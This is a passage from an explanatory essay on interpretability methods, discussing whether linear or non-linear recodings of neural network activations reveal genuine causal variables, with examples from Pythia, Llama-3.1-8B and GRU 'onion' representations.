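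The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear recodings scored 100 per cent on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem also occurs in models the theorem does not cover. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible recoding scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The score for linear recodings rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

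Investigators who allow only linear recodings may miss an onion representation, but if they allow every recoding, they can "find" any algorithm they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. There is no agreed limit on which recodings to allow.

The dilemma has limits in practice. One algorithm, which copies the first object before doing anything else, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of recoding. Further tests suggested that the recoding network was too small for it. The recoding for the language model also failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences.

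That failure supports Geiger and colleagues' reply. They accept that an unrestricted recoding gives a kind of control over the network, but they expect a good explanation to predict new behaviour. Someone who has learned to compare two relations should handle arrows as well as faces and shapes. A recoding that works only for familiar names has not identified a general procedure, even if it scores 100 per cent on them.

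### Linear recodings can mislead too

Allowing only linear recodings doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear recoding can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one causal variable.

For example, suppose one coordinate of a network represents whether a sentence's subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1), and another makes the next verb singular (below 0) or plural (above 0). The vector for "The man" is then (−1, −1), and the vector for "The woman" is (1, −1). Now recode every vector (x, y) as (x, y − x):

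1. "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "The woman" becomes (1, −2).
2. Copying the first coordinate from "The woman" to "The man" gives (1, 0).
3. Undoing the recoding gives (1, 1), so the network now produces a plural verb.

It looks as though gender controls the number of the verb, but the network contains no such connection. The recoding created it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must steer the output, and the groups must be compact enough relative to their distance from the steering thresholds. The result holds even if the two directions are perpendicular and concern unrelated concepts. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

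They found the gender effect in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. That feature was implausible to begin with, but their second example is plausible. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry the one" variable. Changing that variable to "no carry" should turn the answer 91 into 81. They could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations alone, but they found it with high accuracy using the slightly more flexible map.

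Two further checks suggest that the carry variable is spurious. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, though other components may have compensated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also moved activations to many points in the subspace and recorded the model's answers. The direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. In contrast, when they tested a feature that the model does use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the inputs lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

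### Non-linear variables in language models

Geiger and colleagues write that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, and the statement is still in a version of their paper that cites work from 2026. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as linear. The evidence Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite includes the onion study, which did not use a language model, and the multidimensional features of Engels and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues count as linear.

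The failure of rotations to find the carry variable is a weak candidate for a counterexample, because the later checks suggest that the feature is spurious. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger candidate in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They report that Llama-3.1-8B arranges ages, temperatures, days and colours along curves and curved surfaces. When they moved activations gradually from the centre for one value to the centre for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. They conclude that this structure lies outside the linear representation hypothesis, which they take to describe each concept as a ray.

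However, a curve can lie inside a flat subspace of a few dimensions, as a circle lies in a plane. A linear recoding can then isolate the whole subspace, even though no single direction can represent the concept. Bhalla and colleagues analyse such curves with a model in which each concept occupies a flat subspace and the concepts add together. Their result is therefore evidence against one-dimensional features, but it does not clearly refute the statement of Geiger and colleagues. Testing whether magnitude matters on these curves would require moving an activation along a ray from the origin and checking whether the network's output shifts to a different age or temperature. Moving between two centres usually does not isolate the effect of magnitude, because it changes both length and direction.

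### Four questions, applied to the onion representation

An investigator can use four questions to decide whether a magnitude calls for more than directions with strengths:

1. Does the magnitude vary with the content of the input?
2. Does later computation use the variation?
3. Can a fixed projection read the information?
4. Does a richer description predict the results of new interventions with few free parameters?

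If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the magnitude does not represent anything that the network uses. If a fixed projection can recover the information, the graded account is enough. The fourth question protects against recodings that would fit any network.

**Variation with content.** The strength of a falls from 1 to 0.4 when a moves from first to second place. Measuring the norm would miss this change, because a + 0.4b and 0.4a + b both have a norm of about 1.08.

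**Use by later computation.** In the two smallest GRUs, replacing a token at the scale used for its position usually produced the intended sequence, but replacing supposed subspaces almost never did.

**Reading by projection.** Consider the four sequences of two tokens:

| Sequence | Strength of a | Strength of b | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, b | 0 | 1.4 | b |
| b, a | 0.4 | 1.0 | a |
| a, b | 1.0 | 0.4 | b |
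| a, a | 1.4 | 0 | a |

The two strengths always add up to 1.4, so the four memories lie on a straight line. Any projection keeps their order along the line, reverses it, or gives them all the same value. Because the second token alternates along the line, no projection with a single threshold can identify it.

For a GRU with 64 dimensions, the onion formula uses a vector for each of the 30 tokens and four numbers for each coordinate, for a total of 2,176 parameters. A rotation of the same space has 2,016, so a much larger parameter count doesn't explain why the onion formula succeeded where rotations failed. But the formula also worked on large GRUs that store each position in its own subspace, so the investigator needs a prediction that distinguishes an onion code from a subspace code.

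Inserting a token at the front would provide one. In the toy model, multiplying the memory a + 0.4b by 0.4 and adding c gives

c + 0.4a + 0.16b

which should make the network output c, a, b. No new parameters are necessary. If each position had its own subspace, shrinking the memory would leave a in the first subspace, where it would mix with c. A trained GRU may need a different factor for each coordinate, taken from the scales already fitted. If no fixed set of factors moves every token back by one place, the code is less like an onion than the toy model suggests.

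Csordás and colleagues do not report this experiment. For their smallest GRUs, the answers to the first three questions support a richer description than directions alone, and the fourth question has only a partial answer. The simplest description that fits combines a direction for each token, a scale for each position, and a reader that removes the strongest token at each step.
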